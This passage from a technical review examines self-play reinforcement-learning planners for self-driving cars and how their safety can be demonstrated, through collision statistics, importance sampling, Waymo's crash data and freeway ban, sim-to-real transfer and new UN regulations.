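TerraZero, a newer system from the company Applied Intuition, shows that Gigaflow's success was not a one-off. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, report that a single policy trained by self-play took first place on both Val14 and InterPlan, a collection of rarer and more interactive situations. They describe it as the first fully learned planner to lead both, and it used no human demonstrations. Several differences between the three projects could explain why Tartu's results were so much weaker:

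| | Gigaflow | Tartu | TerraZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training maps | Synthetic CARLA maps | One real city | Waymo, nuPlan and CARLA maps |
| Other traffic | Copies of the policy and stationary vehicles | Copies, parked vehicles and pedestrians on fixed paths | Copies and many kinds of rule-based road users |
| Vehicle motion | One model for all types | One model with hidden variations | Different models for cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians |
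| Traffic rules | Penalty for red lights | Penalty for touching a red stop line | Penalties for each violation, which can also stop or remove the vehicle |

Gigaflow had trained on versions of the CARLA maps, but the Tartu policies had not. Sisask and colleagues suspect that this is why their car stopped halfway through tight turns. Unfamiliar maps can't fully explain the performance gap, however, because on Waymax, where neither system had trained on the maps, the Transformer collided in 2.20 per cent of scenarios and Gigaflow in 0.43 per cent.

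**Route information.** In Gigaflow, each observed point on a lane comes with its distance to the next goal, which indicates which turning is shorter. The Tartu policies received only the positions of the next two waypoints. This difference may explain many of their wrong turns, though nobody has tested it.

The reward's missing stop-sign penalty and narrow definition of a red-light violation directly lowered the CARLA scores. The red-light loophole is harder to explain, because the Tartu researchers believe they modelled traffic lights much as Gigaflow did, and Gigaflow rarely ran a red light. TerraZero can remove a vehicle that breaks a rule, which would cancel any gain from the violation, but only if the rule covers the detour.

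Gigaflow's policy trained on 9,500 years of experience, compared with 630 for Tartu's Deep Sets network and 57 for its Transformer. Both Tartu networks were also about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. More experience clearly helped Gigaflow, but network design evidently matters too, since the Transformer collided half as often on Waymax as Deep Sets despite having an eleventh of its experience. Larger networks made little difference in Tartu's preliminary experiments, but they might in a longer run.

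TerraZero changed all of these at once, so it is unclear which change contributed most to its success. It adds construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians to each map. Self-play alone would not produce these situations, and InterPlan tests many of them. TerraZero's training maps also include the nuPlan cities, so the policy may have trained on some of the road layouts in Val14.

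Simulator speed is no longer the main obstacle. Wu and colleagues measured 745,000 steps a second for PufferDrive and 1.3 million for TerraZero on one server GPU, and 2.8 million for TerraZero on eight. They list Gigaflow at 530,000 on eight GPUs, but that is its training speed before filtering, and Gigaflow's developers report 1.2 million with filtering. The systems differ much less in speed than in how they drive.

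*SHRED* (2026) trains vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together, giving each type its own goals, rewards and motion model. Self-play also extends to planners that drive from camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, 2026) reports that the performance of these planners rises in proportion to the amount of self-play.

### Making self-play drivers behave like people

A policy that gives way on the wrong road needs some information about human conventions. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh et al., 2025) provides this information through a reference model, a traffic model trained on recorded human driving. For each situation, the model gives the probability that a human driver would choose each of 200 short movements. Self-play then proceeds as usual, with two additions to the objective.

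The first is a reward for likely actions, log π_ref(a | s), where π_ref is the reference model's probability of action a in situation s. The second is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities π are from the model's:

KL = sum over all actions of π(a) · log(π(a)/π_ref(a))

The likelihood reward and the KL penalty have different effects. Suppose that 60 per cent of human drivers wait at a junction and 40 per cent go. A policy that always waits gets an average likelihood reward of log 0.6 = −0.51, while one that waits 60 per cent of the time gets −0.67. The reward therefore favours always taking the most common action. The KL divergence is 0.51 for the policy that always waits and zero for the one that matches the human mix, so the penalty preserves the variety in human driving. In the experiments, most of the improvement came from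 the KL penalty. The likelihood reward alone made the vehicles slightly more realistic when they always took their most probable action, but less realistic when they chose randomly from their five most probable actions.

The simulated vehicles were evaluated with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which scores how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. HR-PPO, an earlier method, keeps the self-play policy close to a simpler imitation of human drivers. SMART and CAT-K learn mainly from recordings. The distance is the average gap between the simulated and recorded paths in the closest of several simulations.

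| Method | Realism score | Distance from recorded path | Scenarios per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 0.710 | 12.7 m | 212 |
| HR-PPO | 0.716 | 12.3 m | 212 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 m | 212 |
| SMART | 0.720 | 1.8 m | 22.5 |
| CAT-K | 0.766 | 1.5 m | 22.5 |

SPACeR's realism is between that of SMART and CAT-K, but it runs more than nine times as fast because its policy has only about 65,000 parameters. It also raised realism for pedestrians and cyclists to 0.729, from 0.648 with plain self-play.

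The realism score is an imperfect measure of good driving. In one example, the recorded driver turns into a car park and the simulated one continues straight. Both are legal, but the simulated driver scores lower for departing from the recording. Sensor noise also raises the score. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gained two points out of 100 by adding small random errors to their vehicles' positions.

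Chang and colleagues also recommend their vehicles as traffic for testing other planners. They scored 38 planners in different kinds of traffic. The planners' scores in SPACeR traffic correlated less with their scores on replayed recordings than their scores in CAT-K traffic did. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that their vehicles react more realistically, but it could equally mean that SPACeR traffic differs from human traffic in some other way.

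Imitating people may also reduce safety. The reference model learns from recordings, which contain few emergencies, so its guidance is probably least reliable where a mistake matters most. SPACeR's reward also penalizes collisions and leaving the road, so it does not depend on the reference model alone. Wu and colleagues report that TerraZero is about as realistic as the strongest method of this kind without using human demonstrations, which suggests that a reference model is not the only way to get natural-looking traffic. Natural-looking traffic can still break priority rules, which the realism score does not specifically measure.

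### Why more driving does not amount to a proof

Scale exposes the policy to rare situations often enough for it to learn from them, at a tiny cost per kilometre. It also improves functionality and measured safety together, which was difficult for most methods in the earlier sections. As with WiseMove, however, safety is still only a soft constraint. The policy may choose a dangerous action in a situation it never encountered in training, or in one where the reward outweighs the risk.

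Gigaflow's own reward tolerates considerable risk. Take a driver with the highest collision penalty who can reach a goal now or wait ten seconds. With the discount factor of 0.999 per step, waiting reduces the goal's value from 1 to about 0.967. If a crash at 10 m/s costs 4 points and has no other consequences, going now has the higher expected reward whenever the crash risk is below

(1 − 0.967)/(1 + 4) ≈ 0.7 per cent

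The policy nevertheless drove millions of kilometres between incidents, probably because it rarely had to choose between a long wait and a small risk in the traffic it encountered. The same policy could crash far more often in traffic where it faces this choice more frequently.

A safety layer could provide the missing guarantee, but checking every action during training would cancel the gain in speed. SanDRA's check, one of the faster ones, took 33 milliseconds. Running it at each of Gigaflow's trillion steps would take more than 1,000 years on one computer, or ten days on about 38,000 computers. A simpler check, like the one in Aachen that used crude fail-safe manoeuvres, would be faster, but those manoeuvres left the car waiting at most intersections.

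It takes less compute to train without the layer and add it to the finished planner, which makes only a few decisions a second. When Krasowski and Althoff did this with their ships, the goal-reaching rate fell by about half in dangerous encounters but hardly at all in ordinary ones. A planner with thousands of years of practice might propose fewer actions that the layer must reject. But it would also have learned to take gaps that are safe only if the other driver cooperates, and a layer that accounts for every legal movement by other drivers would reject many of them.

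## What collision counts can show about safety

When there is no proof that a planner is safe, the main evidence for its safety is the number of collisions in test drives. A short calculation turns this number into a range of plausible collision rates, which can be wide even when there were no collisions.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a planner collides with probability p in each test drive and that the drives are independent. The probability of n drives in a row without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would still occur 5 per cent of the time:

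(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 drives without a collision, the true collision rate could still be 1 per cent. Bouton and colleagues' 10,000 collision-free runs give an upper bound of 0.03 per cent, three times the 0.01 per cent that their requirement allowed.

The planner that Krasowski and colleagues protected with both safety checks caused no collisions in about 1,450 test scenarios in Aachen, so the upper bound on its collision rate is about 0.2 per cent. A car with a collision rate at that upper bound would crash about every seven weeks if it crossed ten intersections a day.

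Even the 0.2 per cent bound is somewhat optimistic. The researchers trained a separate policy for each of the three junctions, so the bound applies only to the average across the three policies. For Heckstraße alone, with about 288 test scenarios, the bound is 1 per cent. The scenarios may also not be fully independent, since those from the same stretch of recording can contain the same vehicles.

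The evidence is weaker still because the car reached its goal in only about 400 of the 1,450 scenarios, and a car that waits through the rest has little opportunity to cause a collision. If we count only the drives that ended in an arrival or a collision, the bound rises to 3/400, or about 0.75 per cent.

### What a clean test adds to a proof

If the assumptions of the Aachen proof hold, the car never causes a collision. Test drives cannot strengthen that guarantee, but they are still useful because they run the actual program, while the proof is about a mathematical description of the planner. A programming error in the prediction of other vehicles, or a recorded vehicle that accelerated harder than the assumed maximum of 8 m/s², could cause a collision even though the proof is correct.

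A single collision caused by the ego vehicle would have shown that the program or one of the assumptions was wrong. The tests recorded no such collision, which shows only that any such faults rarely cause collisions in similar scenarios. The tests provide no evidence about assumptions built into the simulation, such as the absence of pedestrians, because nothing in the tests could violate them.

### Fourteen collisions in 1,000 episodes

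With look-ahead search, WiseMove had 14 collisions in 1,000 episodes, a rate of 1.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.3 per cent. If the true rate were at the lower end, 1,000 episodes would produce 14 or more collisions only 2.5 per cent of the time, and 14 or fewer would be equally unlikely if it were at the upper end.

The interval assumes that episodes are independent. This seems reasonable here because the collision rate varied no more between Lee and colleagues' 100-episode trials than chance alone would produce. Its standard deviation was 0.96 percentage points, compared with about 1.2 expected from chance. However, every trial with search used the same high-level policy, so a retrained planner's collision rate could lie outside the interval.

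Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many episodes. The search that makes WiseMove's planner safer also makes these tests much slower, and 1,000 episodes with search took about 16 hours. Showing that the collision rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 episodes without a collision, or 20 days on the same computer. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about five and a half years.

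### How many miles on the road?

The same calculation applies to real cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death, the confidence C after n miles without any deaths is

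C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

With C = 0.95 and R = 1 − 0.0000000109, n is about 275 million miles (440 million km). The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 0.0000000109 is 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

This is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars had half the human death rate, the estimate would take twice as long.

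Injuries are easier to study than deaths because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million miles without an injury would be enough. For deaths, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need methods besides test driving to demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

### Making rare events common

Importance sampling is one such method. It tests the planner in traffic that is more dangerous than normal and then corrects for the difference. As *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) explains, each result receives a weight, the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the scenario is in normal traffic and in the test. The estimated collision rate is

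p̂ = (1/n) · sum over all drives of I(x) · f(x)/g(x)

where I(x) is 1 if scenario x ended in a collision and 0 otherwise, f(x) is the scenario's probability in normal traffic, and g(x) is its probability in the test.

Suppose that another car cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 normal drives, and that the planner collides in 10 per cent of these cases but never otherwise. Its true collision rate is one in 100,000. In 1,000 normal drives, the tester would probably see no dangerous cut-in at all. If half of the simulated drives include one, the results might be:

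| | Dangerous cut-in | Other drives |
|---|---|---|
| Share of normal traffic | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Share of test drives | 50% | 50% |
| Weight f/g | 0.0002 | About 2 |
| Test drives | 500 | 500 |
| Collisions | 50 | 0 |

The estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001, which is the true rate. Its 95 per cent margin of error is about 27 per cent either way. Ordinary simulation would need about five million drives for the same precision.

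But a single collision in the right-hand column would have added 2/1,000, or 0.2 per cent, to the estimate, making it about 200 times higher. By the rule of three, 500 drives without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 0.6 per cent in ordinary traffic. The small margin of error is therefore justified only if the tester has other reasons to believe that the planner is safe in ordinary drives. More generally, the test has to include every kind of situation in which the planner is likely to fail.

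Much of the research is about how to choose the test traffic. "Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties" describes a common approach that builds the test around the most likely of the dangerous scenarios. "Flow to Rare Events" (2024) instead uses a neural network to separate the distribution of rare, risky events from that of normal driving.

### Training the traffic to be dangerous

Importance sampling becomes harder on longer drives. A test can change what many vehicles do at many moments, and the weight of the whole drive is the product of the weights for all these changes. Such products vary enormously, which makes the estimate noisy. Changing the vehicles' behavior only at the few moments that matter reduces this noise.

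In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to find these moments. They trained the surrounding traffic and kept the planner under test fixed. They left uneventful driving out of the training data, as Gigaflow later did when training its planner. According to the University of Michigan's test centre Mcity, the remaining data consisted of moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light.

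Feng and colleagues reported that their method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient. They also used it with a real car on motorway and urban test tracks, where augmented reality surrounded the car with simulated vehicles. If the same gain applied to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, 2,750 to 275,000 miles would be enough.

Researchers still use importance sampling, for example in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). But *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that such methods typically need validated simulation models, detailed data or fully specified prior assumptions. It examines which cautious claims are still justified when a fleet's records are too coarse to meet these requirements.

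### When the traffic model is wrong

More simulation reduces random error but does nothing about errors in the traffic model. In the example above, the tester assumed that dangerous cut-ins happen in one of every 10,000 drives. Suppose that on real roads they happen in one of every 2,000. The planner's true collision rate is then five in 100,000, but the simulation still gives an estimate of about one:

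| Simulated drives | Estimated collisions per 100,000 drives | 95% interval | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.73 to 1.27 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.97 to 1.03 | 5 |

The longer test is just as wrong as the shorter one, though it looks more convincing. Its confidence interval accounts only for random variation within the simulated traffic.

This error is easy to correct once somebody measures how often real drivers cut in, because the tester can multiply the weights for cut-ins by five without running new simulations. An error in how the other drivers behave is harder to fix. If real drivers brake harder after cutting in than simulated ones, the planner might collide in 20 per cent of cut-ins instead of 10, and only new simulations with more realistic drivers would reveal this. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) makes a similar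 distinction. Its crash generator, CrashSim, uses data from real crashes because both the mix of crash types and the behaviour leading up to each crash have to be realistic.

Leaving a situation out of the model is even worse. If the simulator contains no roadworks, f(x) is zero for every scenario with roadworks, so those scenarios contribute nothing to the estimate, however badly the planner would handle them.

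### Waymo's record on city streets

Road data avoid the problem of simulated traffic, and there are now enough to estimate some crash rates well. The robotaxi company Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate corresponds to about 180 crashes, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.58 to 0.78.

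The human figure is less certain because Waymo raised it to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74 per cent. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of the advantage may come from modern equipment such as automatic emergency braking.

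An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, found a similar advantage for Waymo. Over roughly 50 million miles, its cars had 1.28 crashes of any kind per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, the same study found that Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

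Crash counts must be divided by distance driven to be compared meaningfully. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, while the company's crash rate per million miles was falling.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. The US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used counts such deaths regardless of fault. It also covers all kinds of roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths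 separately.

Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software. Estimating an injury crash rate of 0.67 per million miles to within 20 per cent would take about 96 crashes, or 143 million miles, on a single version. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so at that pace it would need more than eight months. If Waymo updates the software more often than that, it cannot measure each version's crash rate this precisely before replacing it.

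### The freeway ban

Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven relatively few miles on freeways. The company began driverless passenger rides on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It paused the service in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction sites, then recalled the software. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, counts 13 reported incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area during April and May. Freeway rides resumed in July.

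On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV noted that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action in response to incidents in May.

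The low crash rate and the ban are compatible, because an average barely reflects what happens in rare conditions. Suppose Waymo's cars drive one mile in 10,000 through a certain kind of roadworks, and the injury crash rate there is 100 times their average. This would raise the overall rate by only about 1 per cent, from 0.67 to 0.68 crashes per million miles. In 271 million miles, the cars would drive about 27,000 miles through such roadworks and have about two injury crashes there, too few to stand out.

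Crash statistics can also miss the problem entirely. Waymo said the November construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Some of the 13 incidents behind the recall took place in Phoenix, but federal crash data listed none there related to freeway construction. The road workers may have been lucky. Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety figures can make such unusual cases seem less important.

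The crash rate and the ban both concern the whole system, including the vehicle's perception and the remote staff who assist it, and the published figures do not show how Waymo trained its planner. Neither is therefore evidence for or against planners trained with reinforcement learning.

Measuring performance in a rare condition requires counting how often the cars encounter it. The 13 incidents do not give a failure rate, because that also depends on how many closures the cars handled correctly. If new software passed 30 closures without entering any of them, the rule of three would still put the upper bound on its failure rate at 10 per cent per closure. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent would take 300 closures without an entry, as varied as those on real freeways.

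## From the training simulator to the road

Few planners trained with reinforcement learning have driven a real car. When one does, it can lose performance wherever its simulator differed from reality. This transfer gap has four main parts, and each one breaks a different assumption behind a safety proof:

| Part of the gap | Example | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The tracking software reports a slow car as faster than it is | The planner knows where other road users are and how they are moving |
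| Vehicle dynamics | The brakes are less effective on a wet road | The car moves as its model predicts |
| Other people's behaviour | A driver accelerates harder than the assumed maximum | The predicted area contains every movement that the proof has to cover |
| Rules | The training map treats stop signs as give-way signs | The formal rules match the law on the road |

Applying a measured collision rate to the road assumes that the test drives are representative of road driving. An error in any of the four parts can make this assumption false without changing the collision count in simulation.

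Even a small perception error can invalidate a safety proof. In the earlier example, an ego vehicle at 15 m/s needed to stay 13.8 m behind a car at 10 m/s. If the leader is actually travelling at only 8 m/s, it can stop within 4 m instead of 6.3 m, and the safe distance rises to 16.1 m. An ego vehicle that mismeasures the leader's speed and keeps 13.8 m will hit the leader if the leader brakes fully, even though the proof contains no mathematical mistake.

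The program can allow for such errors if their maximum size is known. If the speed measurement is never more than 2 m/s too high, the program can assume the lowest possible speed and keep 16.1 m. This restores the guarantee but takes up 2.3 m more road. A margin doesn't help if the sensors miss a vehicle completely.

Runtime monitors have the same weakness. In simulation, WiseMove's monitor uses the true state of the traffic to check whether the car obeys the traffic rules. On a real car, it would have to rely on the perception software, whose errors could lead it to report that the car had obeyed every rule when it had entered an occupied intersection.

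### From WiseMove to WiseSim

The Waterloo group studied the transfer gap by moving policies from WiseMove, a fast two-dimensional simulator, to WiseSim, a detailed three-dimensional one. According to *Transfer Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2021), WiseSim reproduces the dynamics and software stack of the group's real car. A policy in WiseSim must therefore handle perception errors, whereas WiseMove originally supplied exact positions and speeds. Training directly in WiseSim would have narrowed the gap, but Balakrishnan thought it would require too much computation for reinforcement learning.

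Perception errors were the largest part of the gap. Balakrishnan added a crude imitation of them to WiseMove and trained a new policy, which did better in WiseSim than a carefully constructed set of hand-written rules. Randomising the simulated environment improved the policy further. The final policy reduced failures due to perception errors from 10 to 2.75 per cent.

That is a large gain from an easy change to the training simulator, but it still leaves about one failure in 36 runs. The smallest test that could give a failure rate of exactly 2.75 per cent is 400 runs with 11 failures, for which the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 1.4 to 4.9 per cent.

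Perception may matter less in other systems. This study's policy made only high-level decisions and left steering and braking to other software, which probably made it less sensitive to vehicle dynamics. In Tartu, where the policy controlled steering and acceleration, dynamics were the first obstacle.

The learned policy also relied less on measured velocity than the hand-written rules did, because velocity measurements in the target simulator are unreliable. A simple statistical model shows why this makes sense. Suppose that the true speeds of other cars average 8 m/s with a standard deviation of 3 m/s, and that measurement errors are independent of the true speed and have a standard deviation of e. The best linear estimate of a car's speed is then

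estimate = 8 + w · (measured speed − 8), where w = 9/(9 + e²)

With e = 1 m/s, w is 0.9 and the estimate stays close to the measurement. With e = 3 m/s, w falls to 0.5, so the best estimate for a car measured at 2 m/s is 5 m/s. A hand-written rule that treats this car as almost stationary could send the ego vehicle into its path. A policy trained with noisy measurements can learn from its rewards how much weight to give them, while a programmer has to work this out for each rule.

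Balakrishnan also distilled the policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a decision. Usually this means letting the policy drive, recording what it observes and decides at each step, and fitting a tree to those decisions. People can read such a tree and look for questions that make no sense. However, a tree small enough to read may disagree with the network in some situations, so a proof about the tree applies to the car only if the tree drives it. The exercise also showed that writing rules by hand to handle perception errors efficiently is not trivial.

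The study measures transfer from one simulator to another, and real sensors may fail in ways that WiseSim does not reproduce. Balakrishnan suggests further tests with more driving scenarios and fewer constraints.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains a policy in many slightly different versions of a simulator:

1. The designer lists the simulator's uncertain parameters, such as the size of position errors, the share of missed detections and the car's maximum braking, and chooses a range for each.
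2. At the start of every episode, the program draws a random value for each parameter.
3. The policy drives the episode without access to these values.
4. The learning algorithm updates the policy as usual, and the next episode starts with new values.

If ξ stands for one set of values and J(π, ξ) for the expected return of policy π with those values, training maximises the average

E[J(π, ξ)] over all ξ that the program might draw.

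Ideally, the real car is then one more version of the simulator. This robustness can reduce functionality. If the ego vehicle's maximum braking varies from 4 to 8 m/s², the safe distance in the example above varies from 27.9 to 13.8 m. A policy without information about its braking strength must either always keep the longer gap or accept some risk. A policy can avoid this choice only by observing the effects of its commands and correcting for them, as the Tartu policies learned to do when the researchers randomised steering and acceleration.

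Training to maximise the average score can also produce a policy that fails under rare conditions. Suppose that 1 per cent of episodes have weak brakes, that following closely then ends in a crash one time in ten, and that the penalty for a crash is 50 points. Following closely lowers the average score by only 0.01 × 0.1 × 50 = 0.05 points per episode through crashes. If it also earns 0.1 points per episode by saving time, the policy will follow closely. The designer can counter this by simulating weak brakes more often than they occur on the road.

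Errors the designer did not anticipate are harder to deal with, and wider ranges may not help. Suppose that a detector misses 10 per cent of pedestrians, averaged over all camera frames. If the simulator removes pedestrians at that rate independently in each frame, it hides the same pedestrian for five frames in a row only once in 100,000 times. Real misses tend to persist because their causes, such as poor light or an unusual pose, also persist. In the extreme case, the detector misses the same one in ten pedestrians in every frame. The average miss rate is still 10 per cent, but the policy has learned in the simulator that missing pedestrians soon reappear. Varying the miss rate between 0 and 20 per cent would not correct this, because misses would still be independent from frame to frame in every version of the simulator.

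### From object lists to cameras

Gigaflow and WiseMove give the policy a list of objects. A planner that drives directly from camera images also has to learn perception, and rendering realistic images for billions of training steps takes far too long. Two systems from 2026 avoid this by training a teacher to drive from object lists with reinforcement learning and a student to produce the teacher's trajectories from images.

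**Gigapixel** (Rowe) presents a simulator that draws road users as plain boxes and lanes as flat strips. It runs 50,000 steps a second on one GPU and renders images about 1,000 times as fast as HUGSIM, a benchmark that reconstructs real scenes. A teacher policy trains for 25 billion steps. A student policy then controls every vehicle in the simulator for 150 million steps, and in each situation the teacher supplies the trajectory it would have driven. Because the student does the driving, it also learns to recover from its own mistakes. In a test with a smaller network, this method needed about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from images to reach the same driving score.

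The student then has to switch from drawings to photographs. The researchers pair each real camera image with a Gigapixel drawing of the same moment. They freeze the planning part of the network and train the image-processing part to produce the same internal features from the photograph as from the drawing. For a simpler version of the student, the HUGSIM score fell from 33.2 to 18.5 when the features didn't have to match, and to 15.8 when the planning part was trained as well.

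This last stage addresses only the perception part of the transfer gap, and only partially. The boxes cannot represent debris, unusual obstacles, weather or lighting. The teacher may also react to a road user that the student's cameras do not capture, so the student cannot learn why it should brake.

On HUGSIM, the finished self-play planner scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained to imitate human drivers. In the most difficult scenes, where other vehicles try to cause a collision, it scored 21.6 and the imitating planner 32.5. According to Rowe, this is because the self-play planner cautiously yields and often gets stuck, while the imitating planner tends to drive fast and sometimes outruns the attackers. The imitating planner's speed also makes its crashes worse. Over the whole benchmark, it collided at an average of 5.27 m/s and the self-play planner at 1.95 m/s, which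 corresponds to about a seventh of the kinetic energy.

Xiaomi's *DriveZero* (2026) trains a student model to imitate a teacher called DriveRL, which learned in about 21 hours on 96 GPUs. On nuPlan's Val14 scenarios with reactive traffic, DriveRL scored 94.3, slightly more than Gigaflow's 93.8. The student learns from recorded camera images, each paired with the trajectory that DriveRL would have driven from that point, and never drives during training.

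Training the student on the teacher's trajectories alone worked no better than training it on human ones. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short planned trajectories against recorded traffic, a small version of the student scored 93.6 with DriveRL's trajectories and 93.9 with human ones. The score rose to 94.4 when the training data also included DriveRL's trajectories to other goals, such as a turn the human driver had not taken, which recordings cannot supply.

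With additional simulated training data, the full-size student became the first camera-based planner known to its developers to beat the recorded human driver on this benchmark. The individual scores show where the lead came from:

| | No collision | On drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| DriveZero with extra data | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 95.3 |

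DriveZero scored better than the human driver on progress but worse on all three safety measures, so it improved functionality but not safety. The comparison favours the human on safety, because the human's drive is part of the recording and cannot collide with anything else in it. On HUGSIM, where errors can build up, DriveZero scored 46.6, well ahead of Gigapixel's planner, but completed only 54.5 per cent of the route on average.

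**AlpaGym.** NVIDIA's AlpaGym applies reinforcement learning directly to a camera-based model that has already learned from recorded driving. The model, Alpamayo 1.5, has 10 billion parameters and trains in AlpaSim, a simulator that can load scenes reconstructed from real drives. NVIDIA's example reward gives progress a weight of 1, subtracts 10 for a collision and 5 for leaving the road, and slightly penalises distance from the recorded path. If completing a scene counts as 1 and a collision leaves no progress, this reward favours driving on whenever the risk of a collision is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. NVIDIA describes the reward as intentionally simple and recommends adding terms for the failures that developers observe. Its guide explains how to run the training but gives no driving results.

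Of these systems, only DriveRL has a reported test on a real vehicle:

| System | Input | Recorded traffic | Reconstructed scenes | Real vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigapixel's planner | Cameras | NAVSIM | HUGSIM | None reported |
| DriveRL (teacher) | Object list | nuPlan, NAVSIM | – | Small fleet |
| DriveZero (student) | Cameras | NAVSIM | HUGSIM | None reported |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with AlpaGym | Cameras | – | AlpaSim, for training | None reported |

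For the road version of DriveRL, Xiaomi used its own driving logs to set up the training scenes and let the policy control some of the other vehicles. It also randomised the simulator extensively and mixed in recorded outputs from the cars' perception software. These recordings can include cases where the software repeatedly misses the same object, which independent random noise doesn't reproduce. On the car, separate modules detect objects, build the map and supply the goals.

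*DriveZero* describes a demonstration in which DriveRL controlled a car in dense traffic on an urban road. This shows that a policy trained without human demonstrations can drive in real traffic. The demonstration is not evidence of a low collision rate, because the account omits the distance driven and the number of interventions and collisions.

An object list also makes it easier to add a safety layer, which needs the positions of other road users. A safety layer could also check a camera-based planner's trajectories, but it would need separate perception software, and its guarantee would depend on that software.

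### What regulators require of a simulator

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must support this with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Their virtual testing tools have to meet strict credibility criteria.

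The rules consist of two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation. Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the contracting parties have six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. WAM's June report that the rules would probably enter into force within about a month was wrong for Regulation 185.

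Neither text relies mainly on a pass-or-fail driving test. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft Global Technical Regulation, describes a "safety assurance" approach that relies on audited safety management instead of explicit performance figures. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June amendment proposal that would require manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each simulation toolchain.

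Simulation alone will probably not suffice. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a passage from Regulation 185 under which assessors check whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough situations to support the manufacturer's safety claims. Foretellix sells software for measuring this coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading of the regulation.

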